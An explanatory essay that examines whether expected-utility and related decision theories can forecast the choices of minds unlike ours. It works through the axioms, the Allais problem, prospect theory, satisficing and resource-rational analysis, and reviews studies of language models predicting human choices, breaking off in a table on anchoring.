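# Whether rational-choice assumptions can predict the goals and choices of minds unlike human ones

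## What a rational-choice prediction assumes

Rational-choice theory predicts behaviour by assuming that an agent picks the available option that best serves its goals, given its beliefs. Economists developed it to study consumers, investors and firms. People use the same reasoning, usually without naming it, whenever they guess what an animal, an extraterrestrial or an artificial system will do by asking what it would make sense for it to do. Humans depart from the theory in systematic ways, so there is no guarantee that it will work for other minds.

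Suppose a probe of unknown origin enters the solar system, and an analyst predicts that it will leave human spacecraft alone because an attack would put it at risk for little gain. The analyst has to assume what the probe's options are, which here are to attack, ignore, signal or leave. She also has to assume what it believes, since a probe with no information about human weapons has no reason to expect a risk. Finally, she needs to know how good or bad each outcome is by the probe's own standard, including its own destruction, and what rule it uses to choose. A mistake about any of these can reverse the prediction. For example, if the builders made thousands of probes and regard each one as expendable, the risk of losing this one gives it little reason not to attack.

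Expected utility theory is the standard way of filling in the rule. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out a decision problem as a set of options, a set of states of the world that the agent does not control, and the outcomes that options and states jointly produce. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When the probabilities are known, an option amounts to a lottery, which in this literature means any list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The expected utility of a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ is the weighted average

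EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and the rule is to prefer the lottery with the higher average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains two ways to read this formula. One can start from utilities and probabilities and work out what the agent should prefer, or start from the agent's preferences and work back to the utilities. The second direction matters more for unfamiliar agents because it seems to let an observer recover an agent's values from its choices without access to its inner life, though how far that works depends on a theorem.

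### The axioms and the theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in 1944. Write A ≽ B when the agent finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B when it strictly prefers A, and A ~ B when it is indifferent. Write {A, p; B, 1 − p} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise B. The four preference axioms, in a common modern version, apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

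- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: its rankings do not run in circles. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: a good enough chance of the best makes up for some chance of the worst. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 such that B ~ {A, p; C, 1 − p}.
- Independence: whatever two lotteries have in common makes no difference to their ranking. For any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if {A, p; C, 1 − p} ≽ {B, p; C, 1 − p}.

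None of these axioms is trivial. Transitivity has the fewest critics, and is usually defended on the grounds that an agent with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that left it where it began (a money pump). Continuity looks wrong to people who think no chance of winning £10 could justify any risk of death, though Stefánsson points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. Independence is the axiom that human subjects most famously violate.

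Completeness may be the most doubtful of the four axioms for an agent unlike humans. The theorem assumes that the agent can rank every possible lottery, including countless ones it will never face. Stefánsson quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who objected in 1962 that even a rational person might have no honest answer to some highly hypothetical choices. An animal or a machine may have no ranking of outcomes that nothing in its history prepared it for.

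Stefánsson also lists a condition that most presentations leave unstated: the agent values two lotteries equally whenever they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. For example, the agent must value a one-in-eight chance of drawing a prize from an urn as much as the chance to win the same prize by tossing three heads in a row with a fair coin. This rules out an agent that likes or dislikes gambling for its own sake.

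Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also what differ between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices.

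The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything. Philosophers disagree about whether the numbers correspond to something real, such as strength of desire, or only give an observer a convenient way to write the preferences down. The same doubt applies to a related theorem by Leonard Savage, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that the derived functions need not match what the agent believes and wants, but that the best explanation of such orderly preferences is probably that the functions do match. That seems a fair inference about a person, whose wants other people can check in other ways, but there is much less to check it against with an alien probe.

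In 1938 Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference, a preference inferred from what an agent chooses rather than what it says. Some behaviourist economists went further and defined preference as a tendency to choose. On that definition, an agent's preferences are almost automatically complete, because whatever it picks counts as preferred. But the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* treats preferences as judgments about the merits of actions, linked to behaviour much more loosely than that definition allows. An agent can pick an option by mistake or because it doesn't know of a better one. One observed choice also fits many combinations of belief and value. An agent that turns down a bet may dislike risk, or it may think the odds are worse than the observer does.

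A prediction also depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors count any fact about the agent's situation that matters to the agent as part of the outcome. If an agent cares about regret, winning nothing after refusing a sure prize is a worse outcome than winning nothing without having refused one. Describing outcomes this way can show that apparently inconsistent choices are consistent, but it also makes the theory harder to use for prediction, because the observer must already know which differences the agent cares about.

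### One choice, several consistent agents

Suppose an agent must choose between a guaranteed 40 units of some resource and a gamble with a 50% chance of 100 units and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble yields 50 units on average. The table shows the agent's choice under three utility functions.

| Utility of x units | Sure 40 | 50% chance of 100 | Choice | Chance of 100 that would equal a sure 40 |
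|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 6.3 | 5 | takes the 40 | 63% |
| x | 40 | 50 | gambles | 40% |
| x² | 1,600 | 5,000 | gambles | 16% |

All three agents satisfy every axiom, so an observer who knows only that an agent is consistent cannot predict whether it will take the 40. With the square root, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before, which makes the agent risk-averse. With the square, each extra unit adds more, which makes the agent risk-seeking.

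The consistency axioms let an observer predict some of an agent's preferences from one that is already known, but the observer has to learn that first preference some other way. For example, if the first agent takes the sure 40 over a 50% chance of 100, independence requires it to prefer the 40 again when both chances are halved, to a 50% chance of 40 and a 25% chance of 100. Human subjects often switch sides in choices like these.

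The last column of the table shows how an observer could measure the missing utilities. In Stefánsson's example, someone prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus. The experimenter offers her a gamble between an apple and citrus, and looks for the chance of an apple that makes the gamble exactly as good to her as a certain banana. If that chance is 75%, bananas are three quarters of the way up from citrus to apples on her utility scale. For the agents in the table, the corresponding figures are 63%, 40% and 16%. But each measurement fixes only one point, so an observer who knows the utility of 40 units relative to 0 and 100 still can't work out the utility of 70 without assuming something about the shape of the curve between the known points. When predicting a person's choices, observers usually base that assumption on other people.

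### Consistency, human-like weighing, and a goal

The forecast about the probe therefore makes three assumptions that can fail separately: the agent's choices are consistent; it weighs risk, cost and delay roughly as a human would; and it has some particular goal, such as its own survival or profit. The word "rational" tends to cover all three, but the theorem supports none of them and shows only what follows if the agent's choices are consistent.

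The curve of a utility function cannot express every attitude to risk. Expected utility theory values an outcome with utility u and probability p the same as one with utility 2u and probability p/2, so the agent is neutral towards risk in utility, whatever its attitude to risk in money or food. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes agents that disregard very improbable events from agents that care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about reaching the best. It also reports that actual agents rarely behave as expected utility maximizers and are most often risk averse. Critics of the theory make a similar point with two people who both insist that every pound is worth the same to them. One accepts a 50-50 bet to win or lose £100 and the other refuses, and they seem to differ in how they feel about risk rather than in how they value the money.

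Circumstances can also change the answer. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that have to stop acting when their resources run out, and finds that the pressure to survive can make a rational agent either more cautious or more reckless. In the example above, if the agent needs 30 units to keep running, the sure 40 guarantees survival and the gamble halves its chances. If it needs 60, the sure 40 means certain shutdown, and only the gamble gives it a chance of surviving. An observer who does not know the threshold could easily think these choices came from two agents with different attitudes to risk.

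The four axioms also don't determine how much an agent discounts delayed rewards. Suppose two agents that value units linearly can each have 40 units now or 100 in ten years. One discounts the future at 5% a year and values the later sum at about 61, so it waits. The other discounts at 20%, values it at about 16, and takes the 40. Neither has made an error. Someone who predicts that an extraterrestrial civilization would not bother with a project lasting ten thousand years has assumed a discount rate, probably a human one.

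Some direct evidence suggests that a model can choose consistently without weighing outcomes as people do. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that language models complied with the four axioms more when they generated reasoning before answering. They then offered one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, many choices between a sure gain and a lottery. The model switched to the lottery almost exactly where the lottery's average payoff overtook the sure amount. Its fitted utility curve was nearly straight, and it showed little of the extra weight that people put on losses. On that pattern, it should gamble in the 40-or-100 case, where a typically cautious person would take the 40. The model was not always risk-neutral, however, as it strongly avoided bets with unknown odds and almost never gambled when the prompt told it to act afraid. The gambling results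 come from one small model answering stylized questions, so they show that consistency can occur without human-like weighing, but not how often it does.

None of the axioms requires an agent to be self-interested. An agent that gives away everything it acquires can satisfy all four, and so can one that wants to be switched off, provided it ranks its options accordingly. But an agent looks irrational when an observer is wrong about its goal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that language models can appear irrational because people evaluate them by standards that differ from their training objectives. When behaviour serves the assumed goal badly, the observer cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is bad at pursuing that goal or is pursuing a different one.

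### Friedman's as-if defence

Hardly anyone computes an expected utility before acting, and critics of economics have long held this against the theory. The economist Milton Friedman replied in a 1953 essay that we should judge a theory by whether it correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions describe what really happens. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion. Leaves grow around a tree as if each one sought the most sunlight, given the position of its neighbours, although leaves seek nothing. In the same way, Friedman argued, firms behave as if they maximized their expected returns, whatever their managers think they are doing. His essay remains the most cited and most controversial methodological writing in twentieth-century economics, according to the front matter of *The Methodology of Positive Economics*,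 a later volume of studies that shares the essay's title.

If rational-choice theory doesn't require an agent's inner workings to resemble its mathematics, it might apply as well to an octopus or a machine as to a shopkeeper.

But Friedman's reasons for trusting the hypothesis in his own cases are harder to apply to others. We already know that the billiard player is an expert with a record of making shots. Firms that stray far from maximizing tend to lose money and close, so those still in business have passed a kind of selection. Friedman also claimed that economists had applied the hypothesis countless times without seeing it contradicted. His example from physics shows why such experience matters. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts the fall of a compact ball from a roof very well and the fall of a feather very badly. Friedman accepted that a statement of where the formula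 works is an essential part of the hypothesis, and the part most likely to need revision as experience accumulates.

Nobody has that experience with an agent whose record is short or missing, so the analyst does not know whether the rational-choice assumption will predict the probe's behavior well. A long record in a different setting helps somewhat. Friedman accepted that success with one class of phenomena should raise confidence about another, but he said it is hard to say by how much, because that depends on how closely related we judge the two classes to be. When the agent is an alien or a new kind of machine, the dispute is mostly about how closely related they are.

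*Why Look Under the Hood?* (Hausman 2012) argues against Friedman's defence by analogy with buying a used car. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but a buyer still has reason to look under the bonnet as well as take a test drive, because the state of the parts helps predict how the car will run next year and on other roads. People likewise rely on theories in new circumstances, where how realistic a theory's assumptions are is evidence of how well it will predict. I find it hard to see how Friedman's position survives this argument when an observer cannot check an agent's past behaviour, because the main evidence left is what produced the agent and how it works.

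### Kacelnik's three meanings of rationality

Different disciplines use different criteria for calling an agent rational. In 2006, the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished and named three meanings of the term. Philosophers and psychologists typically mean that an agent reached its beliefs or actions by sound reasoning, even if things turned out badly (PP-rationality). Economists mean that its choices are consistent, as the axioms describe, whatever it wants and whatever process produces the choices (E-rationality). Biologists mean that its behaviour serves fitness, roughly the spread of the animal's genes, including the copies its relatives carry (B-rationality).

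An agent can have one of these without the others. *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) credits Kacelnik and his co-authors with showing that the economic axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. A bird that always preferred the smaller of two meals could satisfy every axiom and still starve. A rule of thumb might feed a bird well in its own habitat but produce contradictory choices when an experimenter offers it a set of options that never occurs there.

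Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find no unified definition of a rational agent in artificial intelligence research either. They start from a standard textbook scheme that separates reasoning from behaviour, and separates doing either one well from doing it as humans do.

What the analyst can base a forecast on depends on which meaning of "rational" she chooses. If the probe reasons soundly, she can expect its beliefs to follow the evidence it has, but she still needs to know its purpose. If its choices are consistent, she can extend a preference she has observed to some new cases, but she has not observed any. Of the three meanings, only fitness would give her information about goals. It would apply to the probe's builders, if they evolved, and only indirectly to a machine they made.

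## How well the assumption predicts human choices

People are the natural subjects for testing the rational-choice assumption because researchers have recorded millions of human choices and have no comparable data on minds that nobody has observed. The best-known test is a pair of questions that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people answer them in a way that fits no utility function.

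### The Allais problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version in 1979 with prizes worth about four fifths of a typical household's monthly income. The first question offers a choice between a guaranteed 2,400 and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second offers a choice between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400, with nothing otherwise. Most people choose the guaranteed 2,400 in the first question and the 33% chance of 2,500 in the second.

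Suppose an agent with utility function u gave both answers. Taking the guaranteed 2,400 means that

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the 33% chance of 2,500 means that

0.33u(2,500) + 0.67u(0) > 0.34u(2,400) + 0.66u(0)

and subtracting 0.66u(0) from both sides leaves

0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0) > 0.34u(2,400).

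This contradicts the earlier result. No utilities for the three prizes satisfy both inequalities, so we can't explain the answers by saying the agent is very cautious.

It is easier to see what has gone wrong if 100 numbered tickets decide the outcome:

| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Gamble against it | 2,500 | 0 | 2,400 |
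| 34% chance of 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 33% chance of 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |

Within each question, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option the agent picks, so under the independence axiom they should not affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two questions are identical. But people seem to care a lot about raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% and very little about raising it from 33% to 34%.

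Counting regret as part of the outcome would make these answers consistent, but only an observer who already knew about the regret could have predicted them.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, describes how people choose rather than how they should. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and it replaces probabilities with decision weights. In 1992 they published a revised version with these estimates, the medians from a study of 25 graduate students:

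v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61) for gains, with 0.69 in place of 0.61 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra unit count a little less than the one before, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as an equal gain. The weighting function raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 5.5% and a 99% chance gets about 91%.

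The table applies the formulas to another pair of questions from the 1979 paper.

| Option | Value of the prize | Weight of its chance | Total, to the nearest 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed 3,000 | 1,148 | 1 | 1,150 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.607 | 900 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 1,148 | 0.291 | 330 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.261 | 390 |

Prospect theory predicts that a person will choose a guaranteed 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of choices. If we set the utility of receiving nothing, u(0), to zero, which the theory permits, the first choice means that u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000), so the same person should prefer the 25% chance of 3,000.

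The formulas also reproduce people's usual choices in the Allais problem. The 1992 version weights cumulative chances, starting from the best prize. It gives the guaranteed 2,400 a value of 943, against 871 for the gamble, and the 33% chance of 2,500 a value of 327, against 320 for the 34% chance of 2,400.

The same weights exaggerate small chances, which can explain why someone buys both lottery tickets and insurance. A 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 gets a value of about 26, against 4 for a sure gain of 5, although the average payoff is the same. With losses, the exaggeration makes the person prefer losing 5 for certain to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000.

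### Replications and larger datasets

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky put each question to between 64 and 141 people, mostly students and university staff. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated 17 of their 20 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The money was hypothetical, as in 1979, and the amounts were scaled to local incomes. Of the 16 questions that had produced a clear preference in 1979, 15 did so again in the same direction. The original argument rested on 13 comparisons between questions, and 12 of them replicated.

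However, 77% of the effects measured country by country were smaller than in 1979. In one of the choices in the table above, 65% of participants in 1979 took the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000, but only 51% did in the replication. People still moved away from the safer option when neither option was guaranteed, but by less than in 1979.

Ruggeri and his co-authors calculated that prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in these comparisons and expected utility theory for about 44%. That gap overstates prospect theory's advantage for two reasons. Any choice that fits expected utility theory also fits some version of prospect theory, so prospect theory could not have scored lower. Kahneman and Tversky had also picked these questions because they expected people's answers to violate the axioms.

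The results differ for a much broader sample of questions. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices between pairs of gambles for 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. Participants received real money according to one of their choices. The researchers used neural networks to find the best version of each theory, for example by finding the utility curve that best fitted the data, and tested it on problems not used for fitting. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which gamble the majority chose.

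| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned utility curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, with learned value and weighting curves | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Neural network with no theory built in | 84.81% |

Expected utility theory is less than one percentage point behind prospect theory here, probably because the two make the same predictions for most ordinary gambles. People also exaggerated small probabilities much less in this dataset than in the classic studies. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) later searched for better formulas by computer and found a version of prospect theory that reached 82.4% on nearly the same data, so further adjustments to that theory may add little.

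The largest improvement came from dropping the assumption that a gamble's value doesn't depend on the alternatives. People seem to value a gamble differently depending on what they compare it with, which can violate both independence and transitivity. The mixture of theories allows for this by combining two utility curves and two weighting curves in proportions that depend on the problem. Only one of the utility curves gives extra weight to losses, and only one of the weighting curves distorts probabilities, by exaggerating small chances. People's choices therefore look closer to expected utility maximization on some problems and closer to prospect theory on others.

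The model reached 81% with a utility curve learned from about 9,000 problems that people had already answered, so the figure doesn't show how well rational-choice theory would predict an agent nobody has studied. A curve learned from only a quarter of the data also beat the curves that economists and psychologists had proposed, but that is still more than 2,000 problems. For an unfamiliar agent, an analyst would have to guess the curve. The simplest guess is a straight line, which means always picking the option with the higher average payoff. On the same human data, that rule's picks correlate only moderately, at 0.48, with the share of people choosing each gamble.

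### What people and language models expect of people

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave five language models the gambles from the Peterson dataset and asked what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of picking the higher average payoff, but at only 0.61 with what people actually chose.

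When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned before predicting, its predictions' correlation with the rational rule rose from 0.41 to 0.93, but their correlation with human choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. Those predictions were less rational than its predictions for humans, and closer to what humans chose.

People appear to make a similar mistake about each other. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, participants saw 47 choices that another person had made among groups of sweets or electric shocks, and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item. For the sweets, a model that assumed the chooser was rational reproduced the rankings with a correlation of 0.98. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with the human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models can seem human to us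 because they behave as we expect people to behave. The evidence about people is less direct than the evidence about models, because participants in the sweets experiment didn't have to predict choices between gambles, where the models' predictions went wrong. Treating someone as rational about sweets may also be reasonable.

It isn't clear whether newer models still make the error of maximizing average payoff when they simulate people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two 2024 models, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini, with real participants in lottery games. When simulating people, both models made a different error: they chose more cautiously than the participants did. o1-mini came closer to the human choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning models with conversational ones, but it tests the risky choices the models make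 themselves, which may differ from their predictions about people.

### Centaur

A language model can predict people better if it learns from their choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 160 psychology experiments, written out in ordinary language, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants it had not seen better than specialized psychological models did, including one based on prospect theory, in all but one experiment. Centaur assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 64% to the responses people actually made, compared with 57% for the specialized models.

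Centaur also predicted people's choices fairly well in some experiments outside its training data. For example, it was trained on a learning task about spaceships and could also predict choices in a version about magic carpets. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) uses Centaur in place of human participants, with 25 simulated people in each experiment that AI agents designed. It reports that theories developed this way can generalize to humans.

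The most useful result for predicting unfamiliar minds comes from a study built around four economic games, in which Centaur had to predict the moves of either people or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Its accuracy was 64% for the people and 35% for the artificial agent. Binz and colleagues count this in Centaur's favour because people in the original study were also worse at predicting the artificial agent. But it also suggests that a model that has learned a lot about human choices may be poor at predicting other kinds of agents.

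Critics doubt that Centaur captures even human behaviour as fully as its scores suggest. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a believable series of choices on its own. Suppose one option pays 80% of the time and another 20%, and the rates swap halfway through the experiment. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on most trials, because people mostly repeat their choices. But when it has to make the choices itself, it will stay with the option that now pays less often. Centaur did this in some runs and seemed to choose at random in others. Llama without Centaur's extra training adapted to the swap better, although it was worse at predicting people's next choices.

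Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur unaided on a task about exploring unknown options, and found that its average reward was close to the human average. On the same kind of task, Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. These results are compatible, since two players can earn similar rewards with different strategies. The strategy matters more than the reward to anyone who wants to know what a simulated person would do in a new situation.

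Other critics question what the predictions mean. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur's limited understanding of instructions is a fundamental problem, and Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls the model a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that matching human outputs cannot show that a system thinks as humans do. Sceptics quoted by the science journalist Cathleen O'Grady (2025) note that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person can. An analyst who only wants forecasts could ignore some of these objections, but she has no data for training a model like Centaur on an agent nobody has observed.

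### What human irrationality says about other minds

These results are evidence against applying rational-choice theory to every mind. People violate the independence axiom in a predictable way in every country Ruggeri's team studied, so the preference axioms are not a law that all intelligent agents obey.

That conclusion seems right, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal law. But people sometimes conclude more from the argument than it supports. Humans are a single species with a shared evolutionary history, so their choices provide little evidence of how common such violations are among possible minds, and don't show which way another mind would depart from the axioms. Some researchers trace human biases to limited time and computation, and a mind with other limits might have other biases or fewer of them. The small language model described earlier, Qwen3-4B, showed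 little of the extra weight that people put on losses.

So assuming that an alien probe follows prospect theory would be no safer than assuming that it maximizes expected utility. Prospect theory would also be harder to apply in one respect, because the analyst would need to know the probe's reference point as well as its goals. For example, the prediction could change depending on whether the probe treats losing a sister probe as a loss or as a normal part of exploring. Expected utility theory has fewer unknowns, so it is a convenient starting point, but that is not evidence that the probe's choices fit it.

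People can be irrational and still predictable. In Ruggeri's study, 10 of the 13 comparisons matched prospect theory's predictions in all 19 countries. Individuals vary more. In another replication that Ruggeri's team discusses, nobody showed all nine of the paradoxes tested. The general pattern is still stable enough to be useful, and researchers found it by observing people's choices.

### The best case for the assumption

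Defenders of rational-choice theory can accept all of this and say that the violations matter little in practice. Expected utility theory predicted the majority choice in about four out of five of Peterson's problems, and the best rival added only three or four percentage points. The theory should do better still when nearly any plausible utility function would strongly favour the same option. An analyst can predict that someone will take £100 over £10 without knowing their attitude to risk, but she does need to know that they want money. That knowledge of goals is missing in the case of the probe.

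Some of the strongest evidence concerns the effect of experience. People often refuse to swap something they own for something of equal value because, according to prospect theory, they feel the swap as a loss. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), the economist John List tested this among traders of sports cards and other collectibles. Their reluctance to swap faded as they gained experience, and his follow-up tests suggested that experience caused the change, rather than less reluctant people being more likely to become traders. Familiarity may matter for the Allais problem too. When Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller put it to a representative sample of Dutch people in *Allais for All* (2012), much of the inconsistency in people's choices seemed to come from unfamiliarity with very large prizes.

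Merely knowing about a bias changes people's choices much less. A third of the participants in Ruggeri's study had heard of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but knowing about it had at most a slight effect on their choices.

The evidence that high stakes make people consistent is weaker. Ruggeri's team cites several studies in which people answered much the same way with real money as with hypothetical money. Contestants on the television show *Deal or No Deal* choose between a guaranteed offer and a gamble that can be worth more than most people earn in a year. In a 2008 study of the show, Thierry Post and colleagues found that contestants took more risk after very bad or very good luck, which standard expected utility theory does not predict.

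Market prices and trades can look rational even when individual traders are not. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed this in 1993 by simulating traders that bid at random, except that they could not trade at a loss. The simulated markets still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Economists may therefore predict prices well by assuming that traders are rational. But the market's rules produced much of that order, so accurate price predictions are poor evidence of how any one trader chooses, and even poorer evidence of how a nonhuman mind would choose outside a market.

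## Models of agents with limited time and computation

An agent can fail to maximize expected utility because it can't finish the calculation in time. Models of bounded rationality start from such limits. Any physical agent can compute only so much before it has to act, so these models may seem better suited to unfamiliar minds than prospect theory. But an analyst has to know a particular mind's limits to predict its errors.

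### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon began this line of work in the 1950s. Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone who knows a great deal about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can calculate which course of action is best for him. Simon doubted that this was a good foundation for a theory of how people and firms behave. His alternative, satisficing, is a procedure with few steps:

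1. The agent looks at options one at a time.
2. It compares each option with an aspiration level, which is the least it will accept.
3. It takes the first option that reaches that level and stops searching.
4. If good options turn out to be easy to find, its aspiration level rises. If they are hard to find, the level falls.

One of Simon's examples is a man selling his house who considers any price of $15,000 or more acceptable. Suppose he receives offers of $14,000, $16,000 and $25,000 in that order, and must answer each one before he sees the next. He sells for $16,000. If the offers arrive in the reverse order, he sells for $25,000. His preferences are the same in both cases, so to predict the price, an observer needs to know his aspiration level (here $15,000) and the order of the offers as well as his preferences.

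Simon expected the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that the seller may never have both offers at once. In some situations, accepting the first offer that meets a threshold is the best possible policy. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for each one costs $200. The seller should then take the first offer of at least $18,000. One more offer would have a 20% chance of beating $18,000, by $1,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting equals the $200 cost. If waiting cost $800, the right threshold would be $16,000.

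A seller who works out the best aspiration level is still optimizing, with the cost of search included. Simon's seller usually doesn't know how the offers are distributed, so he bases his aspiration level on rough experience, and it may be far from the best one. In laboratory experiments, most people seem to search item by item and stop once something is good enough.

### Noisy rationality

A different model keeps the idea that agents pursue the best option and adds random error. Under noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that an agent picks option a is proportional to exp(β × u(a)):

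P(a) = exp(βu(a)) / [exp(βu(a)) + exp(βu(b)) + …]

The sum in the denominator covers every available option. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how strongly differences in utility affect the choice. When two options differ in utility by d, the agent picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βd)).

| Difference in utility | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52% | 57% |
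| 1 | 50% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% | 99.99% |

The agent chooses at random when β is zero and almost always maximizes utility when β is large. In between, the more utility a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it.

An analyst can't estimate β from people's choices between sums of money and apply it to another mind, because that mind's utilities may have a different unit. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't fix the unit of utility, and the value of β depends on that unit, since doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

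The formula also can't represent an error that consistently favours the worse option, because every column of the table gives the better option a probability of at least 50%. Suppose someone underestimates how fast debt grows and picks the worse of two loans nine times out of ten. With β at 1, the formula fits her choices only if the worse loan's utility is about 2.2 higher than the better loan's, which is the reverse of what she wants. A negative β would also fit, but it would predict that she would usually choose £10 over £100. Anyone who uses the formula to infer what an agent wants can therefore mistake a consistent error for a preference.

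Another weakness of the formula is that the probability of an error depends only on how much worse the chosen option is. People also make more errors when options are hard to evaluate, even if one is much better than the other. A beginner at chess often loses a queen to a simple trap, although few mistakes reduce a player's chances of winning more.

### Resource-rational analysis

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths try to explain systematic errors instead of treating them as noise. Their approach, resource-rational analysis, asks which mental procedure would serve an agent best once the cost of thinking is included. If H is the set of procedures that the agent's mind can run, the theory predicts that it will use the procedure h in H with the highest value of

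E[utility of the result of using h] − E[cost of running h]

where E means the average over the situations the agent faces, and the cost covers time and effort. Artificial intelligence researchers have a closely related standard called bounded optimality. As Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain, a bounded-optimal agent achieves at least as much expected utility as any other agent with the same computing resources.

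Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues applied the idea to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. Someone asked for the boiling point of water at the top of Mount Everest might start at 100°C, realize this is too high, and adjust downwards. The right answer is about 70°C, but people tend to stop before they reach it. In the researchers' model, the person repeatedly considers a random change to the current estimate and tends to accept it if the new number seems more plausible. Each adjustment removes, on average, a fixed share of the remaining bias, so later adjustments improve the estimate less but take just as long.

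Suppose each adjustment removes half of the remaining error, and the agent loses one unit for each degree of error. The last two columns add this loss to the loss from thinking.

| Adjustments | Remaining error | Total cost if each adjustment costs 3 | Total cost if each adjustment costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30° | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 15° | 18 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 7.5° | 13.5 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 3.75° | 12.75 | 4.05 |
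| 4 | 1.88° | 13.88 | 2.28 |
| 8 | 0.12° | 24.12 | 0.92 |

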